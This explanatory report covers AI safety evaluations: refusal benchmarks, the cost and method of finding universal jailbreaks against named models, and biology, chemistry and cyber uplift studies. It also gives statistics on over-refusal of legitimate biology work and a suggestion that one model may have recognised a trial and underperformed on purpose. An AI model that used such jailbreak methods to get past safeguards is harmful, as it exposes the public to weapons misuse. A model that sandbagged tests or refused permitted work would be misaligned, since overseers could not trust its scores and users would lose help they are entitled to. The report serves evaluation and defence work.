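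Fixed sets of requests are common and particularly prone to this problem. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed test only for known risks, mostly with prompts or triggers chosen in advance. Only two test for unforeseen kinds of failure.

### Which results developers publish

Outsiders could correct for some of these errors if developers published results on a common set of tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares what developers reported for seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all leading developers publish scores on standard capability tests, but most results are missing for the nine tests of safety and responsible AI. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the nine, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongReject, the jailbreak test.

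The nine tests include WMDP and CyBench, so the gaps in developers' reporting cover standard measures of hazardous capability as well as measures of protection. Stanford HAI points out that developers do run internal tests, so the gaps don't necessarily mean that they neglect safety. But they rarely publish the results in a form that allows comparison between companies' models. To get comparable scores for their study, Desai and colleagues had to run the benchmarks themselves, which took about 1,050 hours of computing on advanced AI chips.

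Selective publication tends to make models look safer, and the more the tests disagree, the easier it is for a developer to find a flattering score. Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1-nano and o3-mini each came first among 18 models on a different agent test, so each developer could truthfully have claimed the best safety score. If three tests ranked models independently, any given model would have about a 70% chance of finishing in the top third on at least one of them (1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70).

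## Whether refusal scores predict resistance to determined misuse

Refusal tests grade requests one at a time, but someone determined to misuse a model can keep trying. If a model declines 99% of harmful requests and every try is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in 500 tries is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993

or about 99.3%. With a refusal rate of 99.9%, the chance would still be about 39%. The two refusal rates differ by less than one percentage point, so on a chart of benchmark scores the models would look almost the same.

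### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every try has the same 1% chance of working. But a model can also score 99% by always declining 99 of 100 requests and always answering the other one. Someone who wants that answer then gets it on the first try, and repeating any of the other requests doesn't help.

The failures of some of the best-scoring models cluster in one topic. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on biology requests. The four highest scorers, all Claude models, declined 94% to 96% of the high-risk requests. A single topic, left unnamed for safety, accounted for 42% to 45% of the high-risk requests that these four answered. Most of the 52 models answered every request on that topic, so a person interested in it would usually not need a jailbreak.

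Simply repeating a harmful request seems to achieve little against the leading models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) made each of 360 harmful requests ten times, without any jailbreak, for *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking. A model with an independent 1% chance of answering on each attempt would have answered about 34 of the requests at least once. Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15.

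Real attackers change their approach after a refusal, which can make later tries more likely to work than the first. Developers also adapt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, one of whom runs FAR.AI, say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. They add that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one, so some known jailbreaks probably keep working for longer than necessary.

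Monitoring and account bans change the sum further. Suppose a developer closes an account after 5% of failed attempts. On each try, the user has a 1% chance of success and a 4.95% chance (0.99 × 0.05) of losing the account. The chance of succeeding before the ban is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495) ≈ 0.168

or about 17%, instead of 99.3%. However, someone who could work through ten accounts would have a chance of about 84% (1 − 0.832^10). These figures are invented, but they show that the value of a ban depends heavily on how hard it is to get another account, which refusal benchmarks don't measure. Bans also do nothing about open-weight models.

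A user may also need more than one answer. If a project requires answers to 20 questions and each try has a 1% chance of success, the user will need about 2,000 tries on average. With a jailbreak that works three times in four on any question, the average falls to about 27. Testers therefore look for such universal jailbreaks and record how many hours of expert work or how much money it takes to find one.

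### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. Its experts defeated the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second system took them more than 7 hours and required a new universal jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well. A pass-or-fail test would have failed both systems and would not have shown the roughly 40-fold increase in the effort required.

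That improvement didn't extend to all kinds of requests. The institute often found the same model much easier to jailbreak for requests outside biological misuse. Developers design some filters for only one category of request, and categories with few legitimate uses are easier to block. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Protection was uneven even within a category, and models answered some malicious requests directly.

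In a report covering models up to October 2025, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The answers it extracted with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. The institute compared models' robustness in a public competition with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. GPQA scores explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the variation to how much effort developers put into their defences. This is evidence that safety scores measure more than capability, at least when they measure resistance to skilled human attackers.

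The time experts need to find a jailbreak is a better guide than refusal rates, but it depends on the experts, and a comparison of two systems doesn't establish an industry-wide trend. It also doesn't measure how hard a jailbreak is to use once someone has found it. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack, but if an expert publishes one, a novice can use it immediately, until the developer fixes the weakness.

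### FAR.AI's test of four developers

FAR.AI's leaderboard reports the effort in dollars and tests every model with the same attacks. Timm and colleagues generated 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500 combinations. The 360 harmful requests were split evenly across chemistry, biology, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were plainly harmful, and half were technical requests that outside specialists had reviewed.

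Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers filtered the attacks in three stages. An attack had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in an area, then on at least half of 24. It counted as universal for that area if it then worked on at least three quarters of all 72 requests.

Of the random attacks, 63 were universal in at least one area for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the tester's 500 attacks, 385 were universal for Grok and 231 for Gemini. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

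Grok and Gemini did poorly except in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four main models. Filters may explain much of this. When requests contained no jailbreak, Gemini's outer filters blocked at least 97% of those about biology before the model answered, but at most 3% in any other area. The UK institute had seen a similar imbalance in earlier systems.

The headline prices of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are averages, which divide the cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They imply that the search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. The researchers also made a more careful estimate for an attacker who wants just one jailbreak:

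cost ≈ price per attempt × number of jailbreaks tried × attempts per jailbreak

This attacker screens each candidate jailbreak on 8 requests, tests the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that proves reliable. The estimate also corrects for jailbreaks that are near-copies. Outside biology, the estimated cost ranges from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the area. So Gemini cost less than $300 to break by the first method but not by the second. Grok was the cheapest to break under either method, and Fable and Sol remained the most expensive.

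FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok in every domain tested. The technical report, however, found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology.

The figure of more than $14,200 for Fable and Sol is a statistical lower bound. When none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. An attacker drawing from the same pool would therefore have to try at least about 330 attacks on average before one worked.

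An attacker using different methods might pay much less, or succeed where every attack in the pool fails. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to a model's replies, which they say can be particularly effective against the best-protected models. Their results for Fable and Sol are compatible with the UK institute's finding of a universal jailbreak in every system, because the institute's experts tailored their attacks to each one.

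The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. In a check of 600 responses, the automated graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The graders also didn't check whether the answers were accurate or would help anyone carry out an attack. The prices are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's software, and they exclude the cost of accounts lost to bans.

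FAR.AI sent the developers an unredacted version before publication so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. The published report contains no replies from them.

A ranking the following month by F5, a security company, also placed Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last (*Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not*, 2026). *Analyzing Grok 4.6 safeguards*, from LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, reports that the updated Grok effectively detected malicious intent in biological work and refused no legitimate requests. Biology was the area where Grok 4.5 had already resisted misuse, so this result doesn't show whether the weaknesses in chemistry, explosives or cyber remain.

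### Refusal scores beside jailbreak results

Several of these models also have refusal scores. The table combines BioTIER's results with FAR.AI's. A dash means the tester reported no figure for that model.

| Model | High-risk biology requests declined (BioTIER) | Plain harmful requests answered at least once in ten tries (FAR.AI) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,500 attacks (FAR.AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
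| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.0% | – | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 0 of 360 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.3% | – | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 1 of 360 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | 1 of 360 | 249 |
| Grok 4.5 | – | 15 of 360 | 448 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered just one of the 360 plain requests, so a refusal benchmark built from those requests would have rated them equally safe. Yet 249 of the attacks were universal for Gemini and none were for Sol. Similarly, Grok answered none of the 72 plain chemistry requests, even after ten tries at each, but by the more careful estimate chemistry was its cheapest area to break.

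BioTIER's refusal scores don't match the jailbreak results either. Marshall and colleagues retested Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2 July 2026, the same week that FAR.AI tried to jailbreak them. Gemini refused far more of the high-risk requests than GPT-5.5 did, but FAR.AI jailbroke Gemini and not GPT-5.5.

BioTIER covers only biology, where Gemini also resisted the random attacks, so this second comparison can't show whether refusal scores predict jailbreak resistance within biology. It does show that a good refusal score for biology is a poor guide to how easily someone could get help with explosives from the same model.

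A low BioTIER score can also reflect a developer's policy. Of the 398 high-risk requests, 149 concern dual-use research, which has both legitimate and harmful applications. Marshall and colleagues want models to decline these requests from the general public but answer them for verified scientists. A developer that answers them for more people will score lower, even if its filters reliably block everything it prohibits.

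Robustness tests also give conflicting results. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the top security score, 98.32, in May 2026, although it declined only 41.1% of BioTIER's high-risk requests. GPT-5.5 scored only 65.35 when it entered F5's ranking, yet it withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks. The tests use different attacks and cover different harms. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models.

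Most refusal sets also contain requests that are fairly easy to recognize as dangerous. BioSecBench-Refusal, a test of AI agents doing biology, includes 46 tasks that conceal a hazard. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 13% of such tasks when testers presented them directly, and somewhat more when they asked in a different way. These figures are preliminary because outer filters blocked so many tasks that few were left to test the models themselves.

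### The cost of refusing too much

Over-refusal also does harm, and BioTIER measures part of that harm by sorting its 542 requests into three levels of risk. The highest level has 249 requests that could contribute to a catastrophe, which Marshall and colleagues think models should refuse from everyone except vetted safety testers. The middle level has dual-use requests, and the lowest has harmless ones, many of them deliberately close to dangerous topics.

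Models declined between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of high-risk requests. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless requests. Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, 76.3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. Other strict Claude models answered between 86% and 90%. Most of the wrongly refused requests were on borderline topics such as virology and biosafety, so these refusals mainly affect people who work in those fields.

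Strictness within the Claude family partly followed capability. The large recent models declined more than 90% of the high-risk requests, compared with 41.1% for the small Haiku 4.5 and 28.1% for the older Sonnet 4. Marshall and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra protections Anthropic applies to its most capable models. This difference is to be expected under the threshold approach, but it also means that a company's average is a poor guide to any one of its products.

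How much over-refusal matters depends on how many harmless questions a model receives for each dangerous one. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from the organisation behind BioTIER, says that Sol answered 99% of the harmless requests and declined 66% of the high-risk ones. Suppose Sol and Sonnet 4.6 each receive 10,000 harmless questions and 100 dangerous ones of BioTIER's kind:

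| Model | Harmless questions refused | Dangerous questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,370 | 96 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 66 |

Sonnet refuses 30 more dangerous questions but also 2,270 more harmless ones, or about 76 harmless questions for each dangerous one. That could be worthwhile if one answer might help start a pandemic, but absurd if the same information is in a textbook. In practice, a smaller share of biologists' harmless questions would be refused than in this example, because most of their questions are further from the boundary between harmless and dangerous than BioTIER's.

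Developers can sometimes make a model refuse more high-risk requests without much loss on harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, the share of the high-risk requests that Gemini 3.1 Pro declined rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on the harmless ones changed by no more than about two points. Filters outside the model, which had produced none of its refusals in May, produced nearly all of them in July. Sol's results also suggest that a model can resist jailbreaks and still be useful for ordinary biology.

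Refusal scores can also fall after release, so a score in a launch announcement may be out of date within weeks. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's score on the high-risk requests dropped by 15 points and Grok 4.20's by 12, while Opus 4.8's stayed the same. The requests and the grading hadn't changed, so Marshall and colleagues warn against directly comparing models they tested on different days.

Caution can hinder legitimate work, most clearly in Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that resisted all of FAR.AI's attacks. Anthropic's system switches users to Opus 5, another of its models, for dual-use requests in fields such as virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that Fable therefore "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The company wants to give trusted biologists access, which would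 let it keep strict filters for everyone else. But checking someone's identity doesn't establish their intent, and people can share their login details, as Marshall and colleagues point out.

Strict refusals also protect less when another model will answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 high-risk requests, and using six models raised the total only to 388. No open-weight model declined half of the requests. Not every answer would help an attacker, though. BioTIER records whether a model supplied the substance of what someone asked for, but not whether the information was correct or usable in a laboratory.

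## Biology and chemistry: from test scores to what people can do

A model's answer adds to the danger only if someone can use it. Researchers have studied this in three stages: whether the model answers expert questions correctly, whether a person with the model writes a better plan, and whether that person then succeeds in a laboratory. In biology, the measured benefit is large at the first stage and small and uncertain at the last. In chemistry, there is hardly any published evidence beyond the first stage.

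### Models against experts

SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test on which Beam scored 52%. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. The latest models in May 2026 scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists. Scores have risen quickly. Anterola and colleagues reported about 30% for GPT-4o in August 2024.

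The all-or-nothing marking explains much of why the experts' score is so low. If a question has six statements and someone judges each correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, they get the whole question right only 22% of the time (0.78^6 ≈ 0.22). Someone who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time scores 53%. So a model that more than doubles the experts' score may misjudge about one statement in ten, compared with about two in ten for the experts.

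The UK AI Security Institute uses two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry. Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By October 2025, the best model scored about 60% higher than the experts in biology, which implies a score of about 61%. On questions about biology experiments that have gone wrong, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, which implies a score of about 83%. In mid-2025, models also began to outperform experts at diagnosing problems from photographs. That could matter more to a novice than a slightly higher score on a written test, because a novice may not know how to describe what has gone wrong.

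*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on work a biologist would do at a computer. The researchers gave eight models software tools and three kinds of task: designing pieces of DNA that a laboratory could join together, getting a sequence past the screening that DNA suppliers use, and programming a laboratory robot. They also paid biologists who could write code to attempt the same tasks, with up to five hours for each. Whenever a model gave answers, its average score was higher than the median expert's.

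The comparison somewhat favors the models. Only 9 to 13 experts attempted each task, and they had to write code to solve it, although a biologist designing DNA would normally use a dedicated tool. Some experts lost marks because of programming errors. Liu and colleagues also think that early feedback would have improved the experts' later work.

| Test | Experts | Best model | Room left above the best model |
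|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22% | 61% | considerable |
| UK institute, biology questions | 38% | about 61% | considerable |
| UK institute, biology troubleshooting | 44% | about 83% | some |
| ABC-Bench, designing DNA | 33% | 100% | none |
| ABC-Bench, evading screening | 22% | 78% | some |
| ABC-Bench, programming a robot | 20% | 100% | none |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at the screening task, so they have no score, and the 78% belongs to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Liu and colleagues leave refused attempts out of the averages, which is reasonable for a measure of ability. But as a result, the published results don't show how good three of the strongest models are at the most worrying of the three tasks.

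### Which tests have run out of room

The DNA design task is saturated. When Reflection AI ran it on 13 open-weight models, with no credit for partly correct designs, three passed every attempt they completed. The robot programming task is nearly saturated, with two models at 100%. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI has acknowledged saturation on another widely used set, long-form questions about planning a biological attack. They also consider a test of laboratory protocols close to saturation. The Virology Capabilities Test is not saturated.

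Some newer tests are much harder. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics, up to the point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. Reviewers had turned each laboratory's decision into 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge.

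The scores are low partly because Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that an agent passed too easily. The laboratory's own decision also may not have been the only good one. Still, a novice would need much of their help in choosing the next experiment, and the results suggest that models are much worse at this than at answering questions.

The tests that aren't yet saturated therefore measure only parts of the work. Anterola and colleagues looked for a biological test that isn't saturated, that several organisations accept and that covers the whole path from an idea to an attack, but found none. In cybersecurity, by contrast, an agent can attempt a complete intrusion on a cyber range without hurting anyone.

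### From answers to written plans

People do worse with a model's help than the model does alone. In a Scale AI study described by Hindustan Times, biology novices using models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the experts' average but about half what the latest models score alone. Part of the gap is because the novices had older models. Anterola and colleagues put Claude and GPT models from 2025 at roughly 35% to 41%, so a fairer comparison, with those models, leaves a gap of perhaps ten points.

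Models nevertheless help novices a great deal with work on paper or on a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a comparison of uplift studies, lists a trial with 57 novices in which those using models were 4.16 times as accurate. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the trial covered eight sets of computer-based tasks and that the comparison group had only the internet.

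The UK institute found something similar for written laboratory protocols. It marks protocols out of ten, and a mark below five means at least one essential component is missing. People without a scientific background who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (95% range 2.8 to 7.9). Because this is a ratio of odds, the share of people who succeeded rose by a factor of less than 4.7. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the ratio would imply that about 34% of the group using models succeeded, and if 40% had, about 76%.

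Anthropic has run trials of this kind with several of its models, and Anterola and colleagues have tabulated the results beside virology scores:

| Model | Virology Capabilities Test | Score of written protocols, relative to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | about 35% | 1.82 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 38% | 1.97 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 42% | slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 |

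Anthropic had said in advance that a twofold improvement would be a warning sign, and Opus 4.5 fell just short of it. The next model had a higher virology score but was less helpful in the trial, and its users made more critical errors. This could be chance, since the trials were small and the figures were reported without margins of error. Anterola and colleagues also suggest that Opus 4.6 may have recognised the trial as a test and performed below its ability. Three models are too few to show that a slightly higher virology score leads to better protocols.

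The ratio depends heavily on how well the control group does. If people without the model average 60 points out of 100, even perfect protocols from people with the model would be only 1.67 times as good, so the warning sign could never appear. If the control group averages 10 points, the other group needs an average of only 20 for the sign to appear. The ratio can also differ between trials of the same model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, presumably from a trial with different tasks or participants, and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

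A protocol score also doesn't measure the chance of success. Suppose a protocol has 20 essential steps, and a novice gets 10 right without a model and 19 right with one. Markers who give partial credit would record a 1.9-fold increase, but both protocols would fail in a laboratory until every error was fixed. The assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, addressed the chance of success more directly. Assessors judged no plan to be both much improved by the model and likely to succeed.

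### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence about laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to choose.

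An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so these filters can't explain the result. The staff who judged the finished samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The groups also did not differ significantly on any single task. The difference came closest to significance in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without.

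Other, weaker results suggested some benefit. People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. The researchers then combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

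### What the null result can and cannot show

The trial can't show that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the actual rates were far lower. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, about nine or ten people in the group using them would have finished, instead of the five expected without help. A trial of this size would have detected that difference only about 36% of the time.

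The upper end of the interval is 2.62, so a fourfold or tenfold improvement on a typical task is unlikely, at least for these models and these users. The trial on computer-based tasks found more than a fourfold improvement with models from about the same period. That difference is the clearest sign so far that results on such tasks overstate what novices can do at a laboratory bench.

Averages matter less for misuse than for most questions about novices, because one success may be enough to cause harm. Nine of the 153 participants had completed the core tasks after eight weeks without a teacher, and five of those nine had no AI. The trial provides no evidence that models increased the number of successes, but it shows that some novices can succeed without them. Researchers would need a much larger trial to draw reliable conclusions about the few people who succeed.

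The participants were also novices by design, with at most two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and notice bad answers. Hong and colleagues make the same point about trained researchers. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold, CB-2, concerns expert teams, and a trial with novices provides almost no evidence about them.

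The largest doubt is that the trial used older models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, one of the researchers who ran the trial, had told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice on the same problems. Some of the failures in 2025 were therefore due to the models, and might not occur with newer ones.

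More accurate advice might not have changed the result, since a novice still has to carry it out, but the trial remains a poor guide to what a novice could do with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. No laboratory trial with models from 2026 appears to have been published. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of running wet-lab trials (hands-on experiments with living material) for its more capable models.

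The UK institute has reported better results for novices, which are more worrying for security. In its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship for growing cells. The institute has published few details, and heavier use may not have caused the success, because motivated people may both ask more questions and work more carefully.

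### Hands, materials and equipment

Part of the gap between performance on paper and in the laboratory comes from tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. Participants in both groups of the 2025 trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This makes sense if they needed to see how an experienced person handles equipment or what healthy cells look like.

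Biosecurity specialists disagree about how much protection inexperience provides. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so relying on inexperience is a weak strategy. The trial offers mixed evidence for this argument. More than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells, which many experts had expected to be hard, but very few participants completed all three core tasks, even in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped.

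The trial did not test whether participants could obtain materials and equipment, which is a separate barrier. Participants had a laboratory and an inventory to choose from, whereas an attacker would have to find both without attracting attention. A model could help an attacker find them, but no uplift trial in the comparison measures whether it does.

Anterola and colleagues treat an attack as a chain in which every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply:

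chance of success = chance at stage 1 × chance at stage 2 × … × chance at the last stage

Suppose, using invented figures, that someone has a 30% chance of getting the information right and a 10% chance of succeeding at each of three physical stages. The overall chance of success is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. If a model raises the first figure to 90%, the overall chance triples to 9 in 10,000. Even perfect information would then raise it only to 10 in 10,000. From that point, a virology score could keep climbing for years with almost no effect on the risk, as long as the physical stages stayed equally hard.

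The stages of an attack may not stay equally hard. If someone can attempt a stage in three independent ways, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 27% (1 − 0.9³). Anterola and colleagues warn that treating such a stage as a single obstacle makes an attack look harder than it is. They also expect automation to turn some physical problems into information problems, which models handle better.

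There are early signs of this in legitimate research. Liu and colleagues had o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, write instructions for a laboratory robot, which joined pieces of DNA correctly in all three attempts. A person set up the equipment and passed error messages back to the model. In another project, a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks carried out more than 36,000 protein-making experiments designed by GPT-5. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the project cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%. But people chose the goal, set the limits and improved some of the materials partway through. So far, the robots have replaced some handwork for organisations that already have laboratories and staff, but they are still far from replacing it for a novice working alone.

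### Chemistry

Companies often discuss chemical and biological weapons together, and Anthropic's thresholds cover both, but nearly all of the evidence concerns biology. Reflection AI's own assessment of Beam is typical. It describes seven automated tests and a trial with 20 people for biology, and one multiple-choice test alongside outside testing for chemistry.

That test is the chemistry part of WMDP, with 408 questions. The 13 open-weight models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, and Beam scored 62.4%. Blind guessing earns 25%, so the scores make the models look more knowledgeable than they are. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, the share it knows is

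(score − 25%) / 75%

which gives about 45% for the lowest model, 50% for Beam and 71% for the highest. The sampling error for Beam is nearly five points in either direction, so the distance between Beam and the leader is probably real. The top three models are within 1.2 points of one another, and the test can't rank them.

Concordia AI found that scores on these questions rose only slightly in a year. Models' chemical knowledge may have levelled off, but the test is also poor at detecting progress. In Reflection AI's version, the software records which of the four letters the model assigns the highest probability, without having the model work through the problem, so better step-by-step reasoning might not raise the score at all. On the UK institute's open-ended questions, by contrast, models were improving quickly in chemistry, though from further behind than in biology, and the institute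 says that they now outperform experts with doctorates in both subjects.

Evidence about people is even scarcer. Almost every study compared in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* covers only biology. One exception is a 2024 Anthropic trial in which 30 experts worked on a mix of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks and showed no significant uplift. The trial used Claude 3, which is now several generations old, and its combined result can't isolate the effect on chemistry. The comparison includes no laboratory trial in chemistry, and so no chemistry counterpart to the work of Hong and colleagues.

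Biology results are a poor substitute for chemistry results because the obstacles differ. Chemicals can't multiply as pathogens do, so the harm from a chemical attack depends more directly on how much material someone can obtain and handle safely. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which almost every country has joined, requires governments to control certain toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them. These controls may keep the risk low even if models can supply a great deal of chemistry knowledge, but they may matter less if a model can help someone get around them. No published uplift study appears to have measured that kind of help.

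Researchers know very little about how much help AI models could give in chemistry, and safeguards don't make up for that missing evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 resisted FAR.AI's random attacks in biology but not in chemistry.

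## Cyber: test scores, simulated attacks and real incidents

Researchers test models' cyber abilities much more fully than their chemistry abilities, using tasks that range from short puzzles to complete attacks on simulated networks. Real intrusions also leave traces, and victims, developers and governments publish some of what they find. Researchers can therefore compare tests of single skills with results on simulated networks, and both with real intrusions.

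### Tests of single skills

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its capture-the-flag challenges into four levels of difficulty. The hardest can require up to ten years of experience, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at these challenges 73% of the time, as AISI found in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

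AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, but requires a success rate of 80%, where METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol required 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI thought the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, as it explains in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The difference compounds quickly:

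growth in a year = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

A 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes after a year if it doubled every 8 months, and to about 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, but AISI couldn't tell whether a faster trend had begun, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Without that limit, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

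The 4.7-month estimate is fairly solid for the models before Mythos Preview. Leaving out any one of those models still gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on software tasks give a similar figure of 4.2 months. But experts have timed themselves on only slightly more than a third of the tasks, and the other durations are estimates.

OpenAI has had the same trouble with a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that some of the material had been in the model's training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better on the new set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means memorised answers can't account for the whole improvement.

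### Whole attacks on simulated networks

AISI built its range "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can combine such skills. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, with an average of 16 steps.

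In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer Mythos also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial controls that no model had finished before. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six are compatible with a rate of about 26% to 88%.

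The results do show that capability can rise without a new model. They also depend on how much computing the tester uses. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the study behind the two ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that performance rose by about the same amount each time the computing budget grew by a given factor, with no sign of levelling off.

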